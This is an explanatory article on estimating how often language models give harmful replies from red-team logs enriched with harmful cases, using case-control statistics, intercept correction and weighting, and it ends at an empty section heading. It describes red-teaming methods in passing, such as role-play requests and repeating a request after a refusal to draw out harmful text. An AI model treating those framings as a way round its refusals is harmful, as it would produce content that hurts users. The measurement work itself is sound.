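# Estimating the base rate of harmful AI outputs from red-team logs enriched with harmful cases

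## What a red-team log counts and what a base rate is

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to learn where it fails. With a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the attack is usually a conversation. A tester, either a person or another model, writes prompts meant to draw out something the model should not produce, such as instructions for a crime or abuse aimed at a group of people. A red-team log is a record of these conversations, with the outputs labeled as harmful or harmless. Developers use the logs to find weaknesses and train later models to avoid them.

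The base rate is how often the model gives harmful replies in ordinary use. A red-team log does not show this directly. Half the entries in a log can be harmful even when the product gives only one harmful reply in ten thousand. Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty earlier, in studies that start from people who are already ill, and the statistical theory they developed for it applies to red-team logs within limits.

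### How harm accumulates in a log

Red teams began in military war-gaming, where their job was to think like the enemy, and the practice later spread to computer security and then to AI. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets for language models. Twenty of them treated the work as a skilled search through an enormous space of possible prompts for the ones that succeed. Someone searching this way has little reason to record the everyday requests that the model handles without incident.

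*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one early log in unusual detail. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". After each message, the interface offered two candidate replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This sped up the search, but it also made harmful replies more common in the log than among all the replies the model generated. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies to such prompts are harmful, and that all replies are independent of one another. The worse of two replies is then harmful 19% of the time. A conversation of four turns, the length Anthropic asked for, contains at least one harmful reply 57% of the time, so most conversations would count as harmful even though 90% of the generated replies were harmless.

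The crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation. The log contains 38,961 attacks, and the workers reported success in about 35% of them. About 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, so the 35% figure depends heavily on their habits.

Enrichment can also happen without an attacker, when a team selects the items in real traffic that are most worth labelling. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), a paper on OpenAI's moderation classifier, measures the effect. The classifier scored half a million samples of production traffic, and a procedure called active learning used the scores to choose which samples people should label next. About 40% of the samples chosen this way had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of samples chosen at random from the same traffic, so active learning raised the share of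 undesired content about twelvefold.

Deletion can also enrich a log with harmful cases. If a team keeps every conversation that a filter flagged and deletes the rest after a month, harmful conversations will make up a larger share of its archive than of its traffic, even though nobody set out to collect them. Evaluation sets can be enriched too. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, consist of production prompts that had already led earlier models to misbehave.

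A logged unit with the harmful behaviour is a *case*, and one without it is a *control*. A log is *case-enriched* when cases make up a larger share of it than of ordinary use. This can happen because testers sought out cases, because someone chose to keep them, or because of how a team drew its sample.

### What the grader decides

A *grader* sorts the outputs into cases and controls. It can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a language model with written instructions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the grader as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 or 0. The paper distinguishes the grader from the oracle, which is the verdict that a correct application of the harm criteria would give. Nobody observes the oracle, so every published rate of harmful output is a rate of grader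 verdicts and is only as accurate as the grader.

Graders disagree a good deal. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate a sample of 1,000 attacks, then measured agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker using Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and only 0.49 when the scale was reduced to yes or no.

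Automated graders differ too. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them on identical outputs. On one set of 520 replies from Meta's Llama-3 model, the strictest grader counted 1.9% as successful attacks and the most lenient 7.7%, while a human annotator counted 5.0%. The spread came partly from plain errors, such as counting a refusal as a success because it mentioned bombs, and partly from different definitions of harm. A grader that looks for refusal phrases counts an obviously absurd "fake news" story as a success because the model did not refuse. The human annotator counted such a story only if it could plausibly mislead someone. The 5.0% is only a reference point because it comes from a single annotator, but the fourfold gap between graders does not depend on it.

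The figures in that comparison are *attack success rates*, each the share of attempts in a given test that produced an output the grader judged harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a rate is meaningful only as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on three choices: the set of harmful requests the testers draw from, what counts as success, and the conditions under which the attack runs. If the testers switch to harder prompts, the rate goes up even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's 35% therefore describes its crowdworkers' success against a particular set of models in 2022 and doesn't estimate how often anyone else using those models would have received a harmful reply.

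### Base rates: of what, and among whom

The *base rate*, or prevalence, usually written π, is the share of units in a stated population that show the harmful behaviour. Estimating it requires first choosing the population and the unit, and published figures differ on both.

The *target population* is the body of use that the rate describes, such as all turns on one product in one month. It may exclude some of a product's use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT from conversations whose users allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. They left out temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, the coding tool Codex, the programming interface through which other companies use the models, and any conversation with a file attached. They say their rates best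 represent the conversations that remained. Estimating the rate of harmful replies to uploaded documents would therefore require a different target population.

The base rate also depends on which outputs are counted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would be marked as potentially violating the harassment policy. The estimate covers what the model writes before the product's other safeguards act, and OpenAI expects the rate of violating replies in production to be lower.

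Then there is the unit. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. A conversation contains several turns, and a user may hold many conversations. Take a model that gives a harmful reply in 1 turn out of 10,000, and suppose that every conversation has ten turns and that turns are independent. The share of conversations with at least one harmful turn is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

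or about 1 in 1,000. A user who holds fifty such conversations has nearly a 5% chance of meeting at least one harmful reply. The figures 0.01%, 0.1% and 5% all describe the same model on the same traffic, and a press release could use any of them honestly.

Treating turns as independent is a simplification. A user who has talked a model into one harmful reply will often ask for another, so harmful turns cluster. If all ten turns of every affected conversation were harmful, the rate per conversation would equal the rate per turn, 1 in 10,000. Without knowing the amount of clustering, we can infer only that the rate per ten-turn conversation is between one and ten times the rate per turn.

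Production figures show this kind of gap between rates per user and rates per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are signs in what users write, not harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. If messages were independent, the sevenfold ratio for psychosis or mania would mean that the average active user sent roughly seven messages a week. If users sent more than that, the signs are concentrated in fewer people than independence would predict. The figures for suicidal thinking, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the message count includes implicit indicators and the user count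 includes only explicit ones.

The unit a log counts may differ from the unit in the question being asked. Each entry in Anthropic's log is a whole conversation, but the graders that Williams and colleagues used labelled only the final reply. An analyst has to convert a log and any outside figure to the same unit before combining them. With ten-turn conversations, a mismatch can cause an error of up to tenfold.

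### The case-control study

In a case-control study, researchers recruit people who have a disease and people who do not, then compare the two groups' pasts. The design suits rare diseases because researchers can find existing patients at a hospital. To observe a few hundred cases of a rare cancer by following healthy people, they would need to follow a very large number for years.

The best-known example is *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950). Twenty London hospitals notified Doll and Hill of cancer patients. For each lung-cancer patient, interviewers also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. The study had 709 cases and 709 controls. Among the men, 2 of the 649 cases had never been smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 controls. A difference that large was very unlikely to be due to chance, and Doll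 and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer.

Exactly half of the people in that comparison had lung cancer because the researchers had decided on one control per case. With two controls per case, it would have been a third. Neither fraction measures how common the disease was in London. According to the national figures that the paper quotes, lung cancer killed 10.6 men in every 100,000 a year in the late 1930s.

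To get closer to actual risks, Doll and Hill had to look beyond their own sample. They assumed that their London controls smoked as other Londoners did, used this to estimate how many people in the city smoked each amount, and divided the number of patients in each smoking group by the matching estimate. They stressed that the results were still "not measures of the actual risks" and offered them, very tentatively, as proportional to the risks. Their hospitals had seen only an unknown fraction of London's lung cancer cases.

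### An invented log

A red-team log with labelled outputs has the same form, and a small invented example shows how the theory works. The unit is the turn, and the target population is all turns on one chat product in one month. The log contains 1,000 harmful turns and 1,000 harmless ones from that month, chosen at random within each group, and the grader makes no mistakes. For each turn, the log also records whether the user asked the model to play a character. This feature is realistic, since Ganguli and colleagues found in informal testing that a model which had learned to refuse harmful requests would still produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character.

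| | Role-play request | No role-play request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases (harmful) | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Controls (harmless) | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Whole log | 700 | 1,300 | 2,000 |

Role-play requests appear in 60% of the cases and 10% of the controls. Those percentages are findings about the product, but whoever assembled the log chose its 50% harm share (1,000 of 2,000 turns). If they had kept 9,000 harmless turns instead of 1,000, the share would have been 10%, with no change in the model or its users.

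Two *sampling fractions* link the log to the product. A sampling fraction is the probability that a unit of a given kind in the target population enters the log. Suppose the month had 100 million turns, of which 10,000 were harmful. The 1,000 cases are then a tenth of the harmful turns, while the 1,000 controls are about one in 100,000 of the harmless ones. A harmful turn was therefore about 10,000 times as likely to enter the log as a harmless one, which is why harmful turns make up 50% of the log but only 0.01% of the month's turns.

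Someone who has only the log doesn't know either fraction. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. The share of role-play requests among harmful turns is identified here, so an analyst with a million cases instead of a thousand would know it almost exactly. The base rate is not identified, because the same table could have come from a month with 100,000 harmful turns if the assembler had kept one in a hundred of them.

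## What an enriched log reveals and what it cannot

The invented log has randomly drawn cases and controls and a perfect grader, which is the most favourable design an analyst could hope for. Real red-team logs fall short of this, if only because attackers write prompts that ordinary users don't. The ideal design is still the right place to start, because even here an analyst can't estimate the base rate from the log, though they can estimate several other useful quantities.

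### Many populations, one log

Each turn has recorded features x, which occur with frequency f1(x) among harmful turns and f0(x) among harmless ones. In the invented log, x is just whether the user asked for role-play.

Now pick any base rate π between 0 and 1 and build a population around it. Let a share π of all turns be harmful, with features that follow f1, and let the rest be harmless, with features that follow f0:

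P(harmful, x) = π f1(x)

P(harmless, x) = (1 − π) f0(x)

These probabilities are never negative and they add up to 1, so this is a possible population. If we randomly draw 1,000 harmful turns and 1,000 harmless turns from it, the features of the harmful turns will follow f1 and those of the harmless turns will follow f0, whatever π is. The probability of a particular log is the product of f1(x) over all the cases and f0(x) over all the controls. π doesn't appear in that product, so populations that differ only in base rate produce the same logs with the same probabilities, and no calculation on the log can tell them apart.

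Here are two such populations, with base rates of 1% and 0.001%.

| Per 100 million turns | π = 1% | π = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, role-play | 600,000 | 600 |
| Harmful, no role-play | 400,000 | 400 |
| Harmless, role-play | 9,900,000 | 9,999,900 |
| Harmless, no role-play | 89,100,000 | 89,999,100 |

In both columns, 60% of the harmful turns and 10% of the harmless ones involve role-play, so either population should yield the invented log, with role-play requests in 600 harmful turns and 100 harmless ones. Yet a role-play request leads to a harmful reply 5.7% of the time in the first population, which a safety team would treat as an emergency, and 0.006% of the time in the second.

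An enriched log gives a lower bound on the base rate π. If it contains a thousand distinct harmful turns from a month with 100 million turns, π for that month was at least 0.001%. But calculating the bound requires the month's total, which the log doesn't contain, and the bound is usually too low to be of much use.

### The logistic version

Most analysts record more than one yes-or-no feature, and they usually relate the features to harm with logistic regression. This model assumes that the logarithm of the odds of harm changes in a straight line with x:

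log[P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x)] = α + βx

The slope β measures how strongly the feature is associated with harm, and the *intercept* α sets the overall level of risk. If x is 1 for a role-play request and 0 otherwise, exp(β) is the *odds ratio*, the odds of harm with role-play divided by the odds without it.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference for case-control logistic regression via integrating external summary data*, work out what a case-control sample can say about α and β. Let f(x) be the frequency of x among all turns. Bayes' rule gives its frequency among the harmful ones and among the harmless ones:

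f1(x) = P(harmful | x) f(x) / π

f0(x) = P(harmless | x) f(x) / (1 − π)

Dividing the first line by the second removes f(x), which the analyst doesn't know:

f1(x) / f0(x) = [P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x)] × (1 − π)/π

According to the model, the term in square brackets equals exp(α + βx). Moving (1 − π)/π into the exponent gives

f1(x) = exp(α* + βx) f0(x), where α* = α + log[(1 − π)/π].

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt, because multiplying the feature distribution of the controls by an exponential factor gives that of the cases. The log contains samples from f1 and f0, so enough data will determine both functions, as well as α* and β. But α and π affect the log only through α*. If π is lower, a lower α gives the same α*, and the distribution of the logged data stays the same.

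In the invented log, the ratio f1/f0 is 0.4/0.9 for turns without role-play, and its logarithm, −0.81, is α*. For turns with role-play, the ratio is 0.6/0.1 and its logarithm is 1.79. The slope is the difference between the two logarithms, 2.60, and exp(2.60) is an odds ratio of 13.5. To get α from α*, the analyst subtracts log[(1 − π)/π], which gives −5.41 if the base rate π is 1% and −12.32 if it is 0.001%.

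### Fitting the log as if it were a random sample

In practice, analysts feed the whole log into standard logistic regression software. This is valid for estimating the slopes, even though the software treats the log as a random sample of turns, which it isn't. *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling* (Breslow, Robins and Wellner, 2000) credits this result to J. A. Anderson, who proved it in 1972 for features that take a limited set of values.

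*Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) removed that restriction by showing that an analyst can fit the ordinary logistic model to case-control data as if the data came from a prospective study, which enrolls people first and then records who falls ill. The estimated odds ratios and their large-sample standard errors are valid, so the analyst doesn't need to correct them for the choice to make half the invented log harmful. In that log, the slope has a standard error of 0.12, which puts the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio at about 10.6 to 17.2.

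Breslow and colleagues also help explain why this works. Many populations could generate the same case-control data, and one of them has a base rate equal to the share of harmful cases in the log. The software in effect fits that population. All of these populations have the same slope, so the fitted slope is also right for the real product. The fitted intercept, however, describes a fictitious product on which half of all turns are harmful, as in the log.

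*Efficient semi-supervised inference for logistic regression under case-control studies* (2024) cites a 1979 argument by Farewell that risk within the sample still follows a logistic curve, with the same slope as in the population but a different intercept. The intercept shifts by the logarithm of the ratio between the two sampling fractions. Lee, Scott and Wild, in *On the Breslow-Holubkov estimator*, call the intercept "completely confounded" with the relative sampling rates, because the data determine only the sum of the population intercept and this shift. If the invented log had included 9,000 controls, the fitted slope would still be 2.60, but the fitted intercept would fall from −0.81 to −3.01.

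This matters because the software also prints a predicted probability for every turn. According to a usage note from the statistical software company SAS, these predictions are wrong after such sampling. In the note's simulated example, the true model has an intercept of −3.35 and a slope of 2, so a unit with x = 0 has a 3.4% chance of being an event. The sample keeps every event but only a ninth of the non-events, which should raise the fitted intercept by log 9, to about −1.15, and the predicted chance at x = 0 to about 24%. The note gives two corrections, covered in the next section, and both require the population rate.

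Prentice and Pyke's result also assumes that the logistic model is correct. This always holds for a two-by-two table like the invented one, but it can fail for a model with many features or with a numerical feature such as prompt length. Lee, Scott and Wild, in *Efficient estimation in multi-phase case-control studies*, point out that when the model is wrong, a case-control sample and the complete population will generally lead to different parameter values, even with unlimited data. An analyst who fits a straight line to a curved relationship will get a slope that depends partly on how many controls the log contains. An analyst can easily check for this by refitting the model with half the controls removed at random. If the model is correct, the slopes should stay about the same.

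### What survives the enrichment

Enrichment distorts some quantities and not others, depending on how an analyst computes them. Suppose the team has also built a filter to catch harmful turns, and it flags 900 of the 1,000 cases and 10 of the 1,000 controls. Its *sensitivity*, the share of harmful turns it catches, is 90%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless turns it flags, is 1%. Sensitivity is computed only from cases and the false-positive rate only from controls, so the ratio of cases to controls affects neither.

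In the log, 900 of the 910 flags are correct, or 99%, but this share depends on the ratio of cases to controls, which the log's assembler chose. The table gives these quantities as calculated from the log and as they would be at three possible base rates.

| | In the log | π = 1% | π = 0.01% | π = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for role-play | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Filter's sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
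| Filter's false-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Risk of harm with role-play | 86% | 5.7% | 0.060% | 0.0060% |
| Risk of harm without role-play | 31% | 0.45% | 0.0044% | 0.00044% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99% | 48% | 0.89% | 0.090% |

The log is enough to estimate the quantities in the top three rows, but not those in the bottom three. At a base rate of 0.01%, more than 99% of the flags from a filter that looked almost perfect on the log would be false alarms.

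Medicine has the same rule for diagnostic tests. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* advises against computing the share of positive results that are correct directly from a study with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, because such a study artificially sets the prevalence at 50%. The study can provide the sensitivity and false-positive rate, but the prevalence has to come from another source. *Decision curve analysis revisited* adds that the same applies to an individual patient's predicted risk, and that researchers typically take the true prevalence from the literature, which may not exist for a chat product.

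The SAS note lists "false positive and negative rates" among the results that oversampling distorts, which seems to contradict the table. SAS apparently uses "false positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong, which does depend on the base rate. Readers of a report on a safety filter should check which denominator its false-positive rate uses.

An enriched log is enough to identify sensitivity and the false-positive rate at any threshold, so it is also enough to identify the curve that plots one against the other and the area under that curve. A team can therefore use the log to decide which of two filters ranks turns better, but the log alone isn't enough to work out how many false alarms reviewers would have to read for each real case.

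An enriched log partly reveals relative risk, which here is how many times riskier a role-play request is than other requests. The exact ratio depends on the base rate π. It is 2.8 in the log, 12.8 at a base rate of 1%, and 13.5 at 0.01% or below. An analyst who assumes that harm is rare, without saying how rare, can therefore read the odds ratio as a ratio of risks.

An enriched log can be used to compare two versions of a model. Suppose both versions ran side by side during the month, and 700 of the 1,000 cases and 500 of the 1,000 controls came from the older one. The odds ratio is then (700/300)/(500/500), or 2.3, so a turn with the older version was about 2.3 times as likely to be harmful. This works because a single log covers both versions, and the assembler sampled harmful turns from each at the same rate. If the team had instead built a separate log for each version, with 1,000 cases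 and 1,000 controls in each, the two could not be compared, because both logs would be half harmful even if one version produced harmful turns a hundred times as often as the other.

### More data, better classifiers and priors

More cases would only make the estimate of f1 more precise, and f1 doesn't depend on π. Adding logs from other teams has the same limitation. *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proves that pooling several case-control studies with the same intercept and slopes leaves the intercept unidentified, because the pooled data are one larger case-control study.

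Tang and colleagues found a kind of pooling that works in principle. Suppose a team has two logs from the same traffic, one for harassment and one for help with cyberattacks, each with its own controls. Mixing each log's cases and controls in their true proportions must reproduce the features of the traffic as a whole. If the features are rich enough and relate to the two harms in different ways, only one pair of base rates makes the two mixtures match.

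When harms are rare, the base rate is still mathematically identified, but no log of ordinary size would be enough to estimate it precisely. At a base rate of 0.01%, the share of role-play requests among all turns in the invented product differs from the share among harmless turns by 0.005 percentage points. With 1,000 controls, the standard error of that share is nearly one percentage point, roughly 190 times the difference.

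A better classifier can't extract the base rate from the log either. *Deep non-parametric logistic model with case-control data and external summary information* (2024) replaces the straight line α + βx with an unspecified smooth function g(x). The tilt equation becomes f1(x) = exp(γ + g(x)) f0(x), where γ is log[(1 − π)/π]. Adding a constant to g and subtracting it from γ leaves the equation unchanged, so both the case proportion and the risk function remain unidentified. A classifier trained on the log can learn only the ratio f1/f0, however flexible it is. Even if it separated cases from controls perfectly, it would only reproduce the log's existing labels. Running it on a random sample of traffic would add information that the log doesn't contain.

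A Bayesian analysis can produce an estimate of π even when the data don't identify it, but the estimate then depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. The analyst expresses those beliefs as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. *Bayesian Inference for Population Attributable Measures from Under-identified Models* (Pirikahu, Jones and Hazelton, 2021) does this for a case-control table, with separate priors on the prevalence and on the two feature frequencies. The data update the feature frequencies, but the posterior for the prevalence is identical to its prior. In the same way, if one analyst's prior for π is centred on 1% and another's on 0.001%, the invented log gives neither a reason to change it.

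A worked example by Pirikahu and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They estimated how far the risk of flu-like symptoms among New Zealand abattoir workers would fall if nobody were exposed to the bacterium *Leptospira*. In a random survey of 380 workers, 47 had been exposed and 104 (27%) had symptoms. Pirikahu and colleagues analysed the data as though the numbers of sick and healthy workers had been fixed in advance, and gave the prevalence of symptoms a prior with a mean of about 0.1%, as one might for a rare disease. They estimated that the risk would fall by 0.13 percentage points. An earlier analysis that treated the data as a random survey had found a fall of 4 percentage points, about thirty times as much. The case-control analysis could not correct the prior, whose mean was too low by a factor of more than 200.

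They then kept the same table and put a prior on the share of workers exposed, instead of on the prevalence. The estimate rose to 2.5 percentage points. With this kind of prior, the data do move the posterior for the prevalence, because the prevalence is now calculated from the exposure share and the two feature frequencies. But the result still depends on the exposure share, which the case-control table can't identify on its own. An analyst could easily mistake the posterior's movement for evidence about the prevalence.

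Pirikahu and colleagues picture the problem as a ridge. In an identified model, the set of parameter values that fit the data well shrinks towards a single point as the data grow. Here it shrinks towards a line of values that all fit equally well, and the prior determines which parts of the line are plausible. A Bayesian analysis can still be worth doing, because it carries outside knowledge about π, and uncertainty about it, through to the final estimate. Readers should compare the prior and posterior for π, because if they are the same, the reported base rate reflects only what the analyst believed before seeing the log.

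### When an assumed curve supplies the rate

An apparent exception depends on the link function, the curve that turns α + βx into a probability. Logistic regression uses one particular S-shaped curve, but statisticians sometimes use others. With most of these, a case-control sample can identify the intercept, and therefore the base rate. Breslow and colleagues note that econometrician Stephen Cosslett's 1981 theory of case-control estimation covered other binary models but had to leave out the logistic family because its intercept is not identifiable.

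This follows from the tilt equation, in which changing the base rate multiplies the odds at every x by the same constant. A logistic model can absorb that constant into its intercept, so it fits as well as before. If the model assumes another curve, the multiplied odds will usually no longer follow it, and perhaps only one base rate will make them fit. The estimate of π then comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

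A second invented log shows how much such an estimate can be trusted. Its feature is the number of times the user has already repeated the request after a refusal, which can be zero, one or two.

| Earlier repeats | Cases | Controls | Ratio f1/f0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 640 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 500 | 320 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 250 | 40 | 6.25 |

Each repeat multiplies the ratio by exactly four, so a logistic model with a slope of log 4 fits the table perfectly at any base rate.

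The probit model instead uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which is also S-shaped and looks much like the logistic curve. It fits this table perfectly only if the base rate is 39%. At that rate, the risks for zero, one and two repeats are 20%, 50% and 80%, which are evenly spaced on the probit scale. A third common choice, the complementary log-log curve, fits perfectly only in the limit as the base rate goes to zero.

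The same 2,000 turns can give any base rate, including 39% and practically zero, depending on the choice of curve, which many analysts would make by habit. Analysts can't tell from the log which curve is right, because all three fit it exactly or arbitrarily closely. If the product's true rate were 0.01% and its risks followed the logistic curve, an analyst using the probit curve would overestimate the rate nearly four thousandfold. A larger log with the same proportions would make the error worse in one respect, by narrowing the confidence interval around 39%.

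Even an analyst who knew the right curve would have trouble estimating the base rate when harm is rare. The logistic and complementary log-log curves are almost identical at low probabilities and separate only where the risk is substantial. If every kind of prompt on a product carries a risk well below 1%, the data don't include the part of the curve that could be used to estimate the base rate.

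Ecologists have tested this kind of estimate more than most. They often want to estimate the probability that a species is present at a given place from recorded sightings and a random set of background locations where nobody checked for it. One popular method estimates an absolute probability from such data by assuming a form for the probability curve. *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence* reports simulations in which this method performs well only when the true curve meets a special condition and the samples are not small. It also cites nine earlier papers that warn against relying on such methods for actual probabilities. It describes an alternative that takes the population prevalence from another source.

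## Recovering the rate from a known total or known sampling fractions

The most direct way to supply the information missing from an enriched log is to use one of two outside facts. If someone has already measured the base rate on the same product, the analyst can use it to work out how risky each kind of prompt is. If the team recorded the sampling fractions, meaning how likely each turn was to enter the log, the analyst can use them to calculate a previously unknown base rate.

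### Correcting the intercept

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe the procedure for political scientists who study wars. Their own data cover 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, and in only 1,042 of these was the pair at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random share of the peaceful pairs, fitting an ordinary logistic regression, and then correcting the intercept. The correction uses the share of cases in the sample, ȳ, and the share in the population, which they write as τ and which is the same quantity as π:

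corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[((1 − π)/π) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

The slopes need no correction. In the invented log, half the turns are harmful, so ȳ/(1 − ȳ) is 1. If the base rate π is 0.01%, (1 − π)/π is 9,999 and its logarithm is 9.21. Subtracting this from the fitted intercept of −0.81 gives −10.02, or a risk of 0.0044% for a turn without role-play. Adding the slope of 2.60 gives −7.42, or a risk of 0.060% with role-play. If the log had 9,000 controls, the fitted intercept would be −3.01 and the amount to subtract would be 7.01, so the corrected intercept would still be −10.02.

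Finding π is the hard part, because nobody has a list of every harmful reply on a chat product the way historians have lists of wars. King and Zeng name one possible source as a random sample in which researchers record only the outcome. For a chat product, graders would label a random sample of turns as harmful or harmless, without coding the prompts. A published estimate, such as OpenAI's figure of 0.056% of turns for harassment by GPT-5.5, can also be used if its unit, population and definition of harm match the log's.

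The formula corrects only the proportion of cases to controls. It still requires the cases to be a random sample of the product's harmful turns and the controls to be a random sample of its harmless ones. Prompts written by attackers don't meet either requirement.

### Weighting the log

Economists face the same problem when they sample people according to a choice those people made, such as how to travel to work. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, proposed weighting the observations so that the sample has the same proportions as the population, then fitting the model to the weighted data. Each case gets the weight π/ȳ and each control gets (1 − π)/(1 − ȳ), where π is the share of cases in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample.

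At a base rate of 0.01%, a case in the invented log has a weight of 0.0002 and a control has a weight of almost 2. The 600 harmful role-play turns therefore count as 0.12 of a turn, and the 100 harmless ones count as 200. The risk with role-play is 0.12/200.12, or 0.060%, as before.

Weighting also works outside logistic regression. Van der Laan (2008), in *Estimation Based on Case-Control Designs with Known Prevalence Probability*, shows that methods designed for random samples also work on case-control data if analysts weight the cases by the known prevalence and the controls by one minus the prevalence. A team could use these weights to train a more flexible risk model, for example.

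### Which correction to use

The two corrections agree on the invented log because a model with one yes-or-no feature fits a two-by-two table exactly. They give different answers when the model is wrong. Suppose a log records how often the user repeated a request after a refusal. Among 1,000 cases, 500 had no repeats, 400 had one and 100 had two. Among 1,000 controls, the numbers were 900, 90 and 10. The first repeat multiplies the odds of harm by 8 and the second by only 2.25, but a logistic model with a single slope has to use the same multiplier for both. If the true base rate is 0.01%, the two corrections give these risks:

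| Repeats | True risk | Intercept correction | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0056% | 0.0057% | 0.0062% |
| 1 | 0.044% | 0.038% | 0.031% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.16% |
| All turns | 0.0100% | 0.0111% | 0.0100% |

A logistic model with an intercept always matches the overall rate of the data it is fitted to. Weighting in effect fits the model to the month's whole traffic, so it reproduces the overall rate even though the model is wrong. The intercept correction overshoots the overall rate by 11%, but it is more accurate than weighting for turns with one repeat or none. Adding a separate term for the second repeat would fix the model.

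Weighting wastes some information if the model is right. In *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, Imbens (1992) classes Manski and Lerman's weighted estimator as inefficient, though King and Zeng say the loss is not large. King and Zeng recommend the intercept correction to researchers who are confident of their model and weighting to everyone else. SAS also says that weighting seems to do better when the model is wrong. In SAS's simulated example, where the model is right, the intercept correction came slightly closer to the true probabilities, and the two methods were almost indistinguishable with ten times as much data.

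Weighting also makes the usual standard errors wrong, which can do more damage than the loss of efficiency, because the software treats the weights as amounts of data. On the invented log, the slope has a true standard error of 0.12. With the weights above, the software would report about 4.6, as if the log held a fifth of one harmful turn. If the analyst instead scaled the weights to add up to the month's 100 million turns, it would report 0.02, as if the log held 10,000 harmful turns. King and Zeng found in simulations that White's robust standard errors, an option in most statistical packages, are close to the truth.

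### A base rate that goes in and comes out again

After either correction, the model can predict the risk for every turn on the product. Apart from errors in the model, the average of these predictions only returns the base rate that the analyst entered, so it is not an estimate of that rate. Whether the analyst enters 1% or 0.001%, the average will be close to that figure.

The analyst can't use the log to detect a wrong value of π, because every value fits the log equally well. Combining the log with the outside figure does let the analyst estimate the risk for particular prompts, which neither source allows alone.

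### When the total is known only within a range

Often an analyst can say only that the base rate lies between two values. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, recommend carrying both values through the calculation and reporting the range that results. With π between 0.001% and 0.1%, the invented log gives:

| | π = 0.001% | π = 0.1% |
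|---|---|---|
| Risk with role-play | 0.0060% | 0.60% |
| Risk without role-play | 0.00044% | 0.044% |
| Ratio of the two risks | 13.5 | 13.4 |
| Share of the filter's flags that are correct | 0.090% | 8.3% |

The hundredfold uncertainty about π makes the risks uncertain by almost the same factor but barely changes the ratio between them. A team that only wants to know which prompts to work on first could stop here. A team deciding whether people can review every flag would need a narrower range for π, because it might have to read anywhere from 12 to 1,100 flags for each harmful turn.

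The values at the two ends of the range for π bound the risks and risk ratios, because each moves in one direction as π rises. King and Zeng point out that a difference between two risks can peak inside the range, but this does not happen when harm is this rare.

Sampling error widens the range a little. The share of role-play requests among the controls rests on only 100 turns, so the risk with role-play is uncertain by about 20% in either direction, which widens its range from 0.006%–0.60% to about 0.005%–0.72%. The risk without role-play rests on more turns and is uncertain by only about 8%. Ten times as many logged turns would remove most of that extra width but would not narrow the original hundredfold range. Money for more labels is therefore better spent on narrowing π.

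King and Zeng apply the method to an Italian-led study of 350 people with HIV who had bacterial pneumonia and 700 who did not. Earlier research had estimated that between 9.7% and 29% of people with HIV have an episode of bacterial pneumonia. The original paper reported odds ratios. Using the outside range and allowing for sampling error, King and Zeng could also estimate that a smoker's risk was between 13% and 47%, and a non-smoker's between 5% and 26%.

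A range requires fewer assumptions than a Bayesian prior because the analyst has to defend its two ends but need not say which values between them are more likely. With a prior, that choice would affect the answer however large the log became. Van der Laan also suggests reporting results over an interval of prevalences when the true prevalence is unknown. An analyst who has a survey estimate of π can improve on a range by using Imbens's estimator, which works with population shares that are known, unknown or partly known.

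### When the sampling fractions are known

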